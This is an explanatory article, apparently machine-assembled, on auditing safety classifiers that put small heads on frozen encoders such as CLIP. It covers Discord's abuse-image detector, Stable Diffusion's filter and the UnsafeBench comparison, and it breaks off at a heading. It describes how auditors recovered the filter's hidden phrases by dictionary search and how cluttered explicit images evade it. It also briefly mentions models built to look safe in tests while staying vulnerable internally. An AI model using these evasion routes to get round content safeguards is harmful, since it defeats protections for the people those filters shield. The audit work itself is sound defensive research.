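# Auditing safety classifiers built on frozen embedding models

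## How a small classifier on a frozen encoder works, and what an audit asks

A safety classifier scores a text or an image for some kind of harm, such as hate speech, sexual content or an attempt to misuse a chatbot, and flags the item if the score is high enough. Online platforms use these classifiers to moderate what people post, and AI companies use them to screen what users type into a model and what the model writes back. Many of these systems have two parts. The encoder, a large neural network already trained for general purposes, turns the input into a list of numbers called an embedding. The head, a much smaller classifier, turns the embedding into a score. Developers train only the head and keep the encoder frozen, which means its weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) don't change.

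The head learns from examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless, without being given the rule behind the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that conventional safety classifiers in general have to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. An audit is meant to find out what rule a given classifier inferred, since classifiers that inferred different rules can all do well on the same test set.

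### Embeddings

An embedding is a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The useful information is in directions and distances, and a single coordinate seldom has a meaning anyone could describe. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Similar meanings get nearby vectors because training pushes them together. To train CLIP, OpenAI's pair of image and text encoders, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million captioned images from the internet. At each training step they took a batch of N image-caption pairs and adjusted both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lower it for the N² − N wrong ones. Their batch size was 32,768,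 so each step included more than a billion wrong pairs. Two photographs of dogs on a beach have similar captions, so training moves their vectors toward the same region of the space. Many text encoders learn in a similar way from pairs of related texts.

The distance between two embeddings therefore reflects whatever helped the encoder match its training pairs, which were not matched by harmfulness. An encoder may well place a news report about a bombing close to a threat to carry one out, because the two share a topic and much of their vocabulary.

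### Why builders freeze the encoder

*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that the Singapore government runs for its own AI services, and shows how little data and computing a small classifier can need. The encoder is OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which produces 3,072 numbers per text. The head has 0.85 million parameters and takes up 3.2 megabytes. It was trained on 26,207 texts, whereas fine-tuning a large language model as a guard (training its own weights further) often takes more than a million. In a pilot, the team compared a head of this kind with a fine-tuned guard model of eight billion parameters. Training the head took 60 seconds on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning the large model took 16 hours on a data-centre graphics chip. The two scored about the same on the team's own test set, with F1 scores of 82.9 and 82.1 (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and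 penalises both missed harm and false alarms). On a benchmark of Singlish, the local mix of English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, the large model did better, scoring 89.8 against 85.8.

One embedding can also serve many policies. LionGuard 2 feeds it to seven outputs, six for categories of harm and one for an overall verdict of safe or unsafe. *AISA* (2026), a project on highway construction safety, similarly uses six small networks to fill in six different fields from one embedding of an accident report. The encoder takes up nearly all the running time, so adding a policy adds very little once the embedding exists. On a single processor, LionGuard 2 embeds about 250 tokens (word fragments) a second, while the head alone processes about 15,000.

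The drawback is that a head can use only what the encoder represents, so retraining the head cannot recover a distinction that the embedding has lost. When Tan and colleagues trained the same head on six different encoders, F1 on Singlish ranged from 44.6 to 88.1.

### Four kinds of head

Write z for the embedding of the item under test. The simplest head needs no training at all. The builder stores a reference vector c, which may be the embedding of a known harmful image or, with CLIP, of a phrase that describes the harm, and flags the item when

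cos(z, c) = (z · c) / (‖z‖ ‖c‖) ≥ τ

Here z · c is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, ‖z‖ is the length of z, and τ is a threshold the builder picks.

Logistic regression learns a weight for every coordinate, collected in a vector w, and a constant b. It computes a score and squeezes it into a probability with the sigmoid function:

s = w · z + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Training adjusts only w and b, leaving the encoder's weights unchanged, to give harmful examples high probabilities and harmless ones low probabilities. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) uses a typical recipe. It first rescales each coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then minimises the average of −ln(p) over harmful examples and −ln(1 − p) over harmless ones, plus a penalty on large weights. Examples from the rarer class count for more in the average, which stops the head from calling everything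 harmless.

A small neural network puts a layer of intermediate values between embedding and score. With one such layer, and σ for the sigmoid:

h = max(0, W₁z + b₁)

p = σ(w₂ · h + b₂)

This lets the head respond to combinations, for instance to violent language only when it also addresses someone directly. LionGuard 2 has two shared layers of this type.

A random forest is a collection of T decision trees. Each tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about single coordinates ("is number 17 above 0.2?") and arrives at its own estimate pₜ(z); the forest averages them:

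p = (1/T) Σ pₜ(z)

Linear heads tend to suit embeddings better than random forests do. In *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026), they beat random forests with every encoder in a test that sorted Arabic chatbot prompts into seven categories, probably because encoders spread a concept over many coordinates, while a tree splits on one at a time. Linear heads are also easier to interpret. If logistic regression does well, according to *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026), a nearly flat boundary is enough to separate the classes in the frozen embedding. A single linear layer also makes encoders easier to compare, according to *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026), because most of the discriminating power then comes from the encoder.

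### One example by hand

Suppose an encoder produced only three numbers, and training had settled on w = (2, 1, 3) and b = −1.5. A message arrives with the embedding z = (0.8, −0.3, 0.5). Then

s = 2(0.8) + 1(−0.3) + 3(0.5) − 1.5 = 1.3

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.3)) ≈ 0.79

With a threshold of 0.5 the filter flags the message. With a threshold of 0.9 it lets the message through.

If someone rewords the message so that the third coordinate falls from 0.5 to −0.1 and the others stay the same, the score drops to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38, and the message passes at either threshold. We can't tell from the arithmetic what the third coordinate represents. It might track threats, or the slang of the forum where the labellers found most of their examples of threats.

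Adding (0.3, −0.6, 0) to the original embedding, however, leaves the score at 1.3, because 2(0.3) + 1(−0.6) = 0. A linear head's score depends only on the embedding's component along w, so two messages can get the same score even if the encoder places them far apart.

### Thresholds, error rates and rare harms

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both, so the builder has to accept more missed harm to get fewer false alarms. AUC summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC is convenient for comparing classifiers, but it is a poor guide to a moderator's workload because it doesn't depend on how rare the harm is.

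If one in 10,000 items is harmful, a million items include 100 harmful ones and 999,900 harmless ones. A classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 95 of the harmful items and flags 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% with no loss of recall would still leave about ten false alarms for each hit. The rate would have to fall to 0.01% for roughly half the flags to be correct.

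Real harms can be much rarer than that. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as child sexual abuse material, or 0.00027%. The true share is presumably somewhat higher, since this counts only the items Microsoft found. A classifier with a 1% false positive rate on the same traffic would raise about 96 million false alarms, or about 3,700 for each item Microsoft identified.

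Companies also publish "error rates" that are not false positive rates. The social app Yubo gave the Commission the share of cases flagged by its software on which moderators took no action, which was 20% for 2023 and 13% for 2024. Meta divided the number of items it restored by the number it had acted on, and got 0.12% for 2024. The two companies' figures can't be compared because they measure different things.

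### Where these classifiers sit

Because false alarms accumulate so quickly, a small classifier often serves as the first stage of a cascade, selecting items for a slower, more accurate model to check. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers to select relevant content, which a reasoning model then checks against the written policy. In the example of a million items, the first stage would pass on about 10,000, and the slower model would not have to process the other 990,000. The first stage needs high recall because later stages cannot recover the items it misses. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its reasoning model.

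Developers also use heads and similarity thresholds to clean training data for other models. They score each item in a scraped collection once and discard those that score above the threshold. Tan and colleagues did a milder version of this when they used cosine similarity to remove near-duplicates from LionGuard 2's training set.

The classifier can also guard a language model, in which case it has to answer before the model does. LionGuard 2 can check both the user's prompt and the model's reply. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) includes embedding-based detectors among the guards light enough to run without a GPU, and contrasts them with methods that use only the words, which proved brittle on inputs unlike their training data. Activation probes are similar, but their classifier head uses the internal states of the guarded model as input.

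### Discord's detector for unseen abuse images

The messaging platform Discord provides an example of the simplest design. Platforms have long searched for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by hash matching. A tool such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA computes a short signature, or hash, for each image and compares it with the hashes of images already confirmed by analysts. *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM*, from the industry body Tech Coalition, explains that the tool establishes only that two images are the same and does not interpret what they show. It therefore cannot identify a new image, including one just produced by a generator, because the image is not yet on the list.

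Discord's *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023) describes how its engineers took an open-source model that represents what an image depicts and found that the model's measure of similarity also showed promise for finding new abuse images. The announcement doesn't name the model, but Discord's *Upholding Our Commitment to Safety in 2023 and Beyond* (2023) and the Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2024* (2024) both call the technology CLIP. John Redgrave, then Discord's head of trust and safety, told Albergotti (2023), in *How advances in AI can make content moderation harder — and easier*, that the system looks for visual similarity to images already on the hash lists. This is consistent with comparing each image to stored examples and flagging it if the similarity passes a threshold. A person then reviews every match. If the reviewer confirms it, Discord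 reports the image to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, and the image enters the PhotoDNA database so that hash matching can catch further copies.

It is hard to tell from outside how often the detector errs. In its transparency report, Discord (2026) counts 339,617 reports to the clearing house involving photos or videos in the year to March 2026, and says it granted 8.47% of appeals over child sexualisation content. Both figures combine all detection methods, and the appeals come only from people Discord had already acted against.

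In an open letter summarised in Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*, researchers argue that current detectors produce too many false positives and false negatives for services with hundreds of millions of users. Wilde (2026), in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, reports that prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia tested research classifiers on seized material and found false positive rates of five to seven per cent. Their researchers had tuned the classifiers to miss as little as possible, and the wrongly flagged images included pictures of flowers. Wilde attributes these errors to shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are not what the label means.

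Wilde goes further, arguing that nobody can establish in advance how accurate a detector will be on unseen material, because no one can assemble a representative test set of unidentified images. This seems too strong for false alarms. A platform that reviews every flag can estimate its false alarm rate by dividing the number of flags its reviewers reject by its total traffic, since very nearly all of that traffic is harmless. Missed images are harder to count because no one reviews what the detector passed.

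### Ways of failing

Classifiers of this design go wrong in four main ways, which can overlap.

- Inherited bias: the encoder has absorbed an association, such as one between a group of people and a harm, and the head passes it on.
- Conditional entanglement: the head can tell two features apart in general but confuses them when some third condition holds, which a statistical test for interactions can bring out.
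- Evasion: someone alters a harmful input so that a person would still recognise it but the score falls below the threshold.
- Shift or drift: the inputs stop resembling the training data (distribution shift), or an update to the encoder changes the embeddings of the same inputs (embedding drift), which can make a safety classifier collapse, as *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* shows.

### What an audit asks

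An auditor first asks what the head responds to. A test set cannot show this if its harmful and harmless examples come from different sources, because a head that recognises the source will score very well. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) found that activation probes told data sources apart with an AUC of 0.996 to 0.999, but reached only 0.590 to 0.690 on harmful and harmless requests that matched in surface form.

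An auditor needs to know which groups the classifier's errors affect, because an average can hide a group for which it barely works. When native speakers wrote test cases for LionGuard 2, it classified 85.5% of the Chinese ones correctly and 40.7% of the Tamil ones. Overall accuracy for each group is too coarse because it combines wrongly silencing people with failing to protect them, which are different harms. The auditor therefore needs each group's false positive rate and recall.

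An audit also checks whether performance holds when the wording, topics, image generator or encoder version changes. LionGuard 2 lost only 1.5 points of F1 when its developers added random misspellings and stray punctuation. This suggests that it tolerates careless typing, but it is little evidence of how it would handle someone deliberately trying to get past the filter. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) use the term "audit gap" for the difference between how safely a language model behaves in tests and how robust it stays when someone intervenes on its internals. They deliberately built models with a large gap, which behaved safely but were vulnerable to such interventions.

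The remaining question is whether the evidence is correlational or causal. If a filter flags comments that mention a religion more often than other comments, the mention may be raising the score, or those comments may really be more hostile. The auditor can separate the two explanations by swapping one religion's name for another's and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. With a frozen encoder, the auditor can also edit the embedding directly, as in the three-number example, where lowering one coordinate by 0.6 reduced the probability from 0.79 to 0.38. Such an edit proves that the head depends on that coordinate, but the auditor needs separate evidence that the coordinate means what they think it means.

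## Stable Diffusion's image filter and its seventeen hidden concepts

Stable Diffusion is a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. Stability AI released it to researchers on 10 August 2022. Its developers added a safety filter to the code on 19 August, and three days later the model was released for anyone to download. The filter checks each finished picture and replaces it with a black image if the picture seems too explicit.

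The filter's head is a similarity threshold, as the head of Discord's detector appears to be, but the filter's stored vectors come from short English phrases, which CLIP can compare directly with pictures. The developers published the code without explaining the filter, so *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs how it works from the code.

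### From picture to verdict

The filter works in four steps.

1. The code adjusts the finished picture's pixel values to resemble those of CLIP's training images.
2. CLIP's image encoder, in a version called ViT-L/14, turns the picture into an embedding of 768 numbers.
3. The code computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and three "special care" vectors, each with its own threshold. If any similarity exceeds its threshold, the filter becomes stricter for this picture.
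4. The code compares the embedding with 17 concept vectors, again with a threshold for each. One similarity above its threshold is enough to block the picture.

In the version that Hugging Face (2023) distributes with Diffusers, its library for running image generators, the score for concept number j is

sⱼ = cos(z, cⱼ) − τⱼ + a

where z is the picture's embedding, cⱼ the stored concept vector and τⱼ its threshold. The adjustment a is 0.01 if the picture matched a special care vector and 0 if it did not. The filter blocks the picture if any of the 17 scores is above zero, so adding 0.01 has the same effect as lowering every threshold by 0.01. (Rando and colleagues describe this correctly in their main text, but the pseudocode in their appendix swaps the two values of a.)

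The thresholds for the 17 concepts are low, running from 0.18 to 0.22 (a cosine of 0.19 corresponds to an angle of about 79 degrees). Even a picture and its own caption have a fairly low cosine, because CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings lie in separate parts of the space, a known property that *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls the modality gap. An adjustment of 0.01 is large on this scale because it equals a quarter of the distance between the lowest and highest thresholds.

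Suppose the model generates a harmless picture of a family on a beach. The similarities below are invented, but the phrases and thresholds come from the filter.

| Stored phrase | Similarity | Threshold | Score with a = 0 | Score with a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "young child" (special care) | 0.226 | 0.22 | 0.006 | – |
| "nsfw" | 0.184 | 0.19 | −0.006 | 0.004 |
| "sexual" | 0.165 | 0.18 | −0.015 | −0.005 |

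The picture matches "young child", so a becomes 0.01. This raises the score for "nsfw" ("not safe for work") above zero, and the filter blocks the picture. A picture of adults on the same beach, with the same similarity to "nsfw", would pass.

The developers chose the thresholds by hand. Stable Diffusion's documentation describes them as "hand-engineered", as do the comments in Bumblebee, a library that reimplements the filter for another programming language. According to a comment in the Hugging Face code, users can raise the starting value of *a* to make the filter stronger, but this will block more harmless images. Apart from the encoder, the filter consists of 20 vectors and 20 thresholds, or 15,380 numbers.

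### Finding the hidden phrases

The developers published the vectors but not the phrases behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the phrases with a dictionary search, a method attackers have long used on stolen password files. A careful website stores only a hash of each password, which nobody can reverse, but a thief can hash every word in a dictionary and look for matches.

The auditors did the same with CLIP's text encoder. They ran it on the 10,000 most common English words, two published lists of offensive words, a list of body parts and the names of large Reddit forums, and compared each result with the stored vectors. A cosine similarity of 1 meant they had found the phrase. One pass took about a minute on a graphics card that rents for less than a dollar.

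CLIP embeddings are easier to crack than password hashes because CLIP gives similar phrases similar embeddings, whereas a good hash function gives unrelated outputs for similar inputs. The auditors could therefore tell when a guess was close, and they worked out some two-word phrases from the single words that scored highest. Any filter that stores its concepts as CLIP embeddings has this weakness, since it works only because CLIP places related things near one another.

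The search recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly. For the other two, the auditors' best guesses had cosine similarities of 0.93 and 0.95 with the stored vectors. They also recovered two of the three special care phrases, "young girl" and "young child", and came close to the third. After they released the paper, someone pointed them to a public file listing the phrases from LAION, the organisation that compiled Stable Diffusion's training data. The file confirmed their results and supplied the phrases they had missed. It also showed that a near match can be misleading, because the phrase they had guessed as "naked person", with a similarity of 0.93, referred to a child. The file lists five special care phrases, and nobody has explained why Stable Diffusion uses only three.

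All 17 concepts concern sex or nudity and none concerns violence. This explains why the filter hadn't stopped the violent and gory pictures, some showing children, that the auditors had already generated. The special care vectors don't help block these pictures because they only tighten the thresholds for the sexual concepts. A developer who built an app on Stable Diffusion and relied on its "safety filter" would have needed a second filter for violence, but could not have known this from the vectors.

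The auditors could find the filter's blind spot by reading a list of phrases because its builders had used those phrases to define the rule. A trained head has no such list to recover. The phrases are still only an approximate guide to what the filter blocks, because it responds to whatever CLIP places near a phrase, which may have little to do with the phrase's meaning.

### Harmless pictures that the filter blocked

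In one such case, the auditors asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit and generated 15 versions from different random starting points. The filter blocked eight of them, although they were not explicit. When the auditors replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", the filter blocked none.

Fifteen pictures are enough to show that the difference is probably real. The paper doesn't give the number of pictures for the other four subjects, but if it was also 15 each, and the filter treated Trump and one other subject alike, all eight blocked pictures would be of Trump only about once in 900 tries. The size of the difference is much less certain. Eight blocked pictures out of 15 are compatible with a true rate of about 27% to 79%, and none out of 15 with a rate as high as 22%. The auditors also came across this prompt by chance and tested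 it because the filter had misfired on it. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how often the filter blocks harmless pictures in general, which takes a large labelled benchmark to measure.

The test also does not isolate the effect of the swimsuit, because every picture showed someone in swimwear. Trump's likeness might trigger the filter whatever he is wearing, or only when combined with bare skin. The auditors report that CLIP places pictures of Trump close to the "nsfw" vector, which favours the first explanation, but they give block rates only for the swimsuit prompt. To separate these explanations, they would have needed to test for an interaction by comparing block rates for Trump and someone else, each shown both in a swimsuit and fully dressed.

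Changing the name in a prompt also changes parts of the image other than the face. Stable Diffusion may have drawn Trump with more of his torso bare than Biden, or closer to the camera. Swapping only the face in an otherwise identical picture would remove these other differences.

The blocked pictures that the auditors printed all exceeded the threshold for "nsfw", and some were also close to "uncensored" and "18+". Websites attach these labels to content, whereas "nude" and "naked", which are also on the list, describe what a picture shows. The blocking therefore looks more like inherited bias than a misjudgement about how much skin is visible. CLIP learned from internet captions, and Trump's name may have appeared near such labels more often than other names did, though nobody has tested this explanation.

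Other reports of false alarms are anecdotal. The artist Hannu Töyrylä shared abstract images that matched both a special care vector and one or more of the sexual concepts. In Boykis's *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, a former content moderation engineer describes asking for a picture of dolphins and getting a black image, with no way to tell which concept it had matched. Rando and colleagues later put a tool online that shows which concepts any picture matches.

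RSIP Vision's *CVPR Daily*, a conference magazine, reported that the prompt "Asian woman" could unexpectedly lead to a blocked image. The block may be a false alarm on a picture of a clothed woman, or the generator may have produced nudity that the user didn't ask for. The user sees only a black image and can't tell which happened. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) cites the filter's "high false positive rate" as the reason for not using it to measure inappropriate content, but describes it as suitable for warning users and holding back doubtful pictures.

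### One vector for a whole picture

The filter misses explicit images for a different reason. It compares each concept with a single vector that summarises the whole picture, so if only a small part of the picture is explicit, the harmless parts also affect the vector.

A simple model shows how much unrelated content can lower a picture's similarity to a concept. Suppose a picture contains n equally prominent things, their embeddings are at right angles to one another, and the picture's embedding is their sum, rescaled to length 1. Its cosine similarity to each of them is then 1/√n, which is 1 for a single thing, 0.71 for two, 0.5 for four and 0.33 for nine. Real CLIP similarities cover a narrower range, but they also fall as a picture fills up, while the filter's thresholds stay fixed. Rando and colleagues found that explicit pictures with a lot of unrelated detail could pass the filter,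 in one test about half the time, and that producing them required no knowledge of the hidden concepts.

The auditors suggested cutting each picture into parts and checking every part separately. This would keep the encoder frozen, but the encoder takes the most compute and would have to run many times per picture. They also suggested fine-tuning CLIP to give explicit content more weight, but then the encoder would no longer be frozen.

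A single vector also has trouble recording which property belongs to which object, a task researchers call attribute binding. Kang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a CLIP-like embedding cannot do this at all, even if the encoder is otherwise perfect.

Kang and colleagues start with a picture of two objects, such as a car and a ball. Its embedding should be close to those of "car" and "ball" and far from those of everything else. They show that the best position for it is the sum of the two objects' embeddings, rescaled to length 1, if the embeddings of all the objects point in enough different directions to roughly cancel out.

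Next they add colours. A red car should still be closer to other cars than to a ball, so its embedding can differ only slightly from that of a typical car, and the difference should point toward "red":

red car = (1 − δ) · car + p · red

black ball = (1 − δ) · ball + q · black

Here δ is a small number, and p and q measure how far each colour moves the embedding. The size of p depends only on how closely the object is already associated with red. Cars and balls are about equally neutral in this respect, so p is the same for both, and by the same reasoning so is q.

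The last step is to add the two lines. A red car with a black ball gives

(1 − δ) · (car + ball) + p · red + q · black

and so does a black car with a red ball. The two pictures have the same embedding. No head could tell them apart, however well its builders trained it, and retraining the encoder would not help, because the problem comes from the requirements placed on the embedding.

Real encoders do not meet these assumptions exactly. Kang and colleagues call it a "strong assumption" that a colour moves the embedding straight toward the word for that colour, though they show that the result still holds with some random deviation. In their experiments, two versions of CLIP scored 22.2% and 20.2% on CLEVR-bind, a test of attribute binding where guessing gives 25%. On two other tests where guessing gives 50%, the same versions scored between 61% and 71%, so some information about the pairing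 must survive. All these tests compared a picture with captions by cosine similarity. A low score may therefore mean that the picture's embedding contains the pairing but cosine similarity doesn't detect it, and a trained head might do better. Stable Diffusion's filter has no trained head and uses only cosine similarity. It also uses a larger version of CLIP than the two that Kang and colleagues tested.

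Binding matters most in the filter's special care step, which is meant to protect children. The filter tightens its thresholds for any picture that comes close enough to a special care vector. It then blocks the picture if it is also close enough to a sexual concept, even if the nudity has nothing to do with the child. It could therefore block a picture of a school class looking at a nude classical statue in a museum.

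Kang and colleagues also found a way around the limit without retraining CLIP. CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into small patches and computes an embedding for each before producing a single embedding for the whole picture. Kang and colleagues compared every patch with every word of the caption and trained a small network on the resulting grid of similarities, using about 20,000 examples. Accuracy rose to 39.9% on CLEVR-bind and from 63.1% to 95.7% on a test of natural colours. The encoder evidently still holds much of the information that the single embedding loses, so builders could recover some of it by giving the classifier head more of the encoder's output.

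### The argument over secrecy

Stable Diffusion's developers gave two reasons for hiding the phrases. When Rando and colleagues reported their findings, the developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said that they had wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit content. According to the official documentation, the concepts were hidden "to reduce the likelihood of reverse-engineering this filter", a passage that the contributor natolambert supplied in *Add safety module functionality to readme*. In the discussion of that change, a user asked for at least a broad hint of what the filter detected besides nudity, although it checked for almost nothing else.

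The auditors accepted that sparing users explicit language was a valid reason to hide the list of concepts, but thought the drawbacks outweighed it. Developers who built on the model couldn't judge what the filter would miss, so they couldn't decide whether to add their own protection. A hidden list could also be used for censorship. The auditors cited the long-standing computer security principle that a system should stay secure even when outsiders know how it works. They recommended that developers document their filters, publish known failures and name a contact for people who find new ones. They also thought that removing sexual images from the training data would probably prevent more misuse than any filter on the output.

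The second reason was weak from the start, since the phrases were already public in LAION's file and the evasion the auditors described did not depend on them. People who run the model on their own computers can also leave the filter out. Secrecy therefore did little to hinder people determined to make explicit pictures, and mainly kept information from developers who wanted to prevent such pictures.

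### What image generators use now

The 2022 filter is still in use, though newer models often come without it. According to a reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *SDXL Safety Checker*, Diffusers does not include the filter with Stability AI's later model SDXL, and users who want it have to add it themselves. The hosting company Replicate runs the FLUX.1 image models with code called *cog flux*, which lists the 2022 filter and another from Falcons.ai.

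Replicate's documentation page *Safety checking* says that a safety checker is on by default for people who use SDXL and Flux models on its website. It says that the checker produces false positives and that developers can turn it off when they use the API. It also says that the checker prevents images of violence, but the 2022 filter has no concept for violence, so where Replicate relies on that filter, any such protection has to come from something else.

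Newer systems combine several safeguards. Stability AI now applies filters and classifiers to the inputs and outputs of its online service, and it fine-tunes its models to avoid harmful output. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX models, follows the auditors' advice about training data. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes removing nude and pornographic images before training and then fine-tuning the models to suppress certain concepts. The company reports that the fine-tuning cut vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% in tests that attempted to produce abuse material and intimate images of real people without their consent. The tests did not measure what happens when someone retrains a downloaded model to undo these measures.

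According to the FLUX.2 documentation, reproduced in Unsloth's *FLUX.2 dev*, the licence requires anyone who runs the downloadable model to use filters or manual review. The company also offers filters for other content such as gore, and developers can adjust these filters to suit their applications.

OpenAI has moved further from the 2022 design. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a "safety reasoning model" trained to interpret requests and apply written policies. This model checks the user's text and images before generation and the finished picture afterwards. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. For one of the two released models, 0.52% of the sexual prompts and 0.64% of the violent ones led to an unsafe picture that the user would have seen.

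Those two figures are close partly because the generator itself made safe pictures from most of the violent prompts but from few of the sexual ones. If every block was justified, the safeguards missed about 0.6% of the unsafe sexual attempts and about 3.8% of the unsafe violent ones. The test used only prompts that were meant to break the rules, so it doesn't measure how often the system blocks harmless pictures.

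## Image safety classifiers on CLIP, tested side by side

Stable Diffusion's filter is one of several image classifiers that put a small head on CLIP. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests it on the same images as three others (Q16, MultiHeaded and the LAION NSFW detector). It also tests NudeNet, a nudity classifier that does not use CLIP, and three vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image.

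Researchers use these classifiers both to block unsafe pictures and to measure how often image generators produce them. A classifier that misses a harm therefore also makes a generator look safer than it is.

### The test images

The team took 11 categories of unsafe images from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E and turned them into 158 search phrases. They used these to search LAION-5B, a collection of images from the web, and Lexica, a gallery of images generated mostly by Stable Diffusion. The searches returned 12,932 images. After the team discarded those too unclear to judge, 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe images remained.

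Two authors labelled every image independently, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so some of the classifiers' "errors" are on images that people also disagreed about. The safe images are harder to classify than ordinary photographs because each one came up in a search for something unsafe.

### How the classifiers work

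Q16 is named after question 16 of a questionnaire for documenting datasets, which asks whether the data might be offensive or cause anxiety. In *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) used CLIP's text encoder to embed two sentences, one describing an image as positive and the other as negative. They kept CLIP frozen and adjusted the two embeddings directly to separate a set of labelled photographs as well as possible. The resulting vectors probably match no English phrase, so a dictionary search like the one that exposed Stable Diffusion's concepts would reveal little.

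Write u for the learned negative vector and v for the positive one. Q16 flags an image with embedding z when

cos(z, u) > cos(z, v)

Multiplying both sides by ‖z‖ and rearranging gives

z · (u/‖u‖ − v/‖v‖) > 0

Q16 is therefore a linear head whose constant b is zero, although its developers trained it as a pair of prompts.

The developers trained Q16 on photographs from the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), in which 2,716 people rated 2,941 images. They used the 962 images with clearly negative ratings and the 712 with clearly positive ones, leaving out the 1,267 in between. Q16 sorted 96.3% of the held-out images correctly, and 60 training images were enough to pass 90%, but both results cover only clear cases. A stricter version flagged 40,501 of the 1.3 million images in ImageNet, a standard collection. The largest groups were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, and the flagged images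 also included 554 of ticks and 397 of spiders. The developers meant Q16 to help people document a dataset, and they advised against just removing what it flags.

Several members of the UnsafeBench team had introduced MultiHeaded in *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023). It passes one CLIP embedding to five small heads, one each for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images. They trained it on 800 AI-generated images. Researchers still use it. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) used it to check results from OpenAI's moderation service, and both classifiers indicated that generators built on multimodal language models produce more unsafe images than diffusion models do.

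The LAION NSFW detector screens for sexual content and nudity. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, describe it as a four-layer network that takes CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings as input and was trained on 240,000 examples. LAION used it in a revision that removed 176 million images, about 3% of LAION-5B. NVIDIA offers the same detector on its *NSFW Classifier* page for developers who want to clean their own image datasets.

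NudeNet's developers trained an entire image network on about 160,000 automatically labelled pictures instead of using a pretrained encoder. The three vision-language models were LLaVA and InstructBLIP, which anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-4V, which is now several generations old. Qu and colleagues asked each model about every image using three different prompts and took the majority answer.

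### Scores by category

The table gives F1 scores. The "flag everything" column gives the score of a rule that calls every image unsafe, calculated from the number of images in each category. A dash means that Qu and colleagues judged that the classifier doesn't cover the category.

| Category | Flag everything | Q16 | MultiHeaded | Stable Diffusion filter | LAION detector | NudeNet | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
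| Sexual | 78.6 | – | 75.7 | 78.5 | 73.8 | 62.4 | 84.7 |
| Political | 73.9 | 48.2 | 60.0 | – | – | – | 78.0 |
| Illegal activity | 68.6 | 57.1 | – | – | – | – | 78.0 |
| Shocking | 68.1 | 78.4 | 74.9 | – | – | – | 83.9 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 64.8 | 42.6 | – | – | – | 73.8 |
| Spam | 56.8 | – | – | – | – | – | 53.7 |
| Health | 53.2 | 49.8 | – | – | – | – | 49.2 |
| Deception | 51.6 | 65.2 | – | – | – | – | 67.3 |
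| Harassment | 36.6 | 47.5 | – | – | 44.9 | – | 68.1 |
| Self-harm | 31.4 | 48.3 | – | – | – | – | 59.0 |
| Hate | 27.8 | 53.3 | 29.2 | – | – | – | 42.3 |

GPT-4V had the best overall score, 70.9, against 55.9 for InstructBLIP and 54.9 for LLaVA. On sexual images, none of the four conventional classifiers had a higher F1 than the rule that flags everything. They are still more useful than that rule, which would block every harmless image, but F1 does not count harmless images that are correctly let through.

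Qu and colleagues conclude that classifiers do best on sexual and shocking images and worst on hate, harassment and self-harm. Much of this difference comes from the mix of images, since 65% of those in the sexual category were unsafe but only 16% of those in the hate category. On hate, GPT-4V missed 14.4% of the unsafe images and flagged 42.5% of the safe ones, while Q16 missed 30.6% and flagged 16.6%. With the same error rates but 65% unsafe images in the hate category, GPT-4V would have scored about 82 and Q16 about 78.

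The error rates are still poor. The two systems missed 58 hateful images in common, including some with swastika tattoos. Q16 has the higher F1 on hate, but a moderator most concerned about missed images would prefer GPT-4V.

### Categories that nobody trained for

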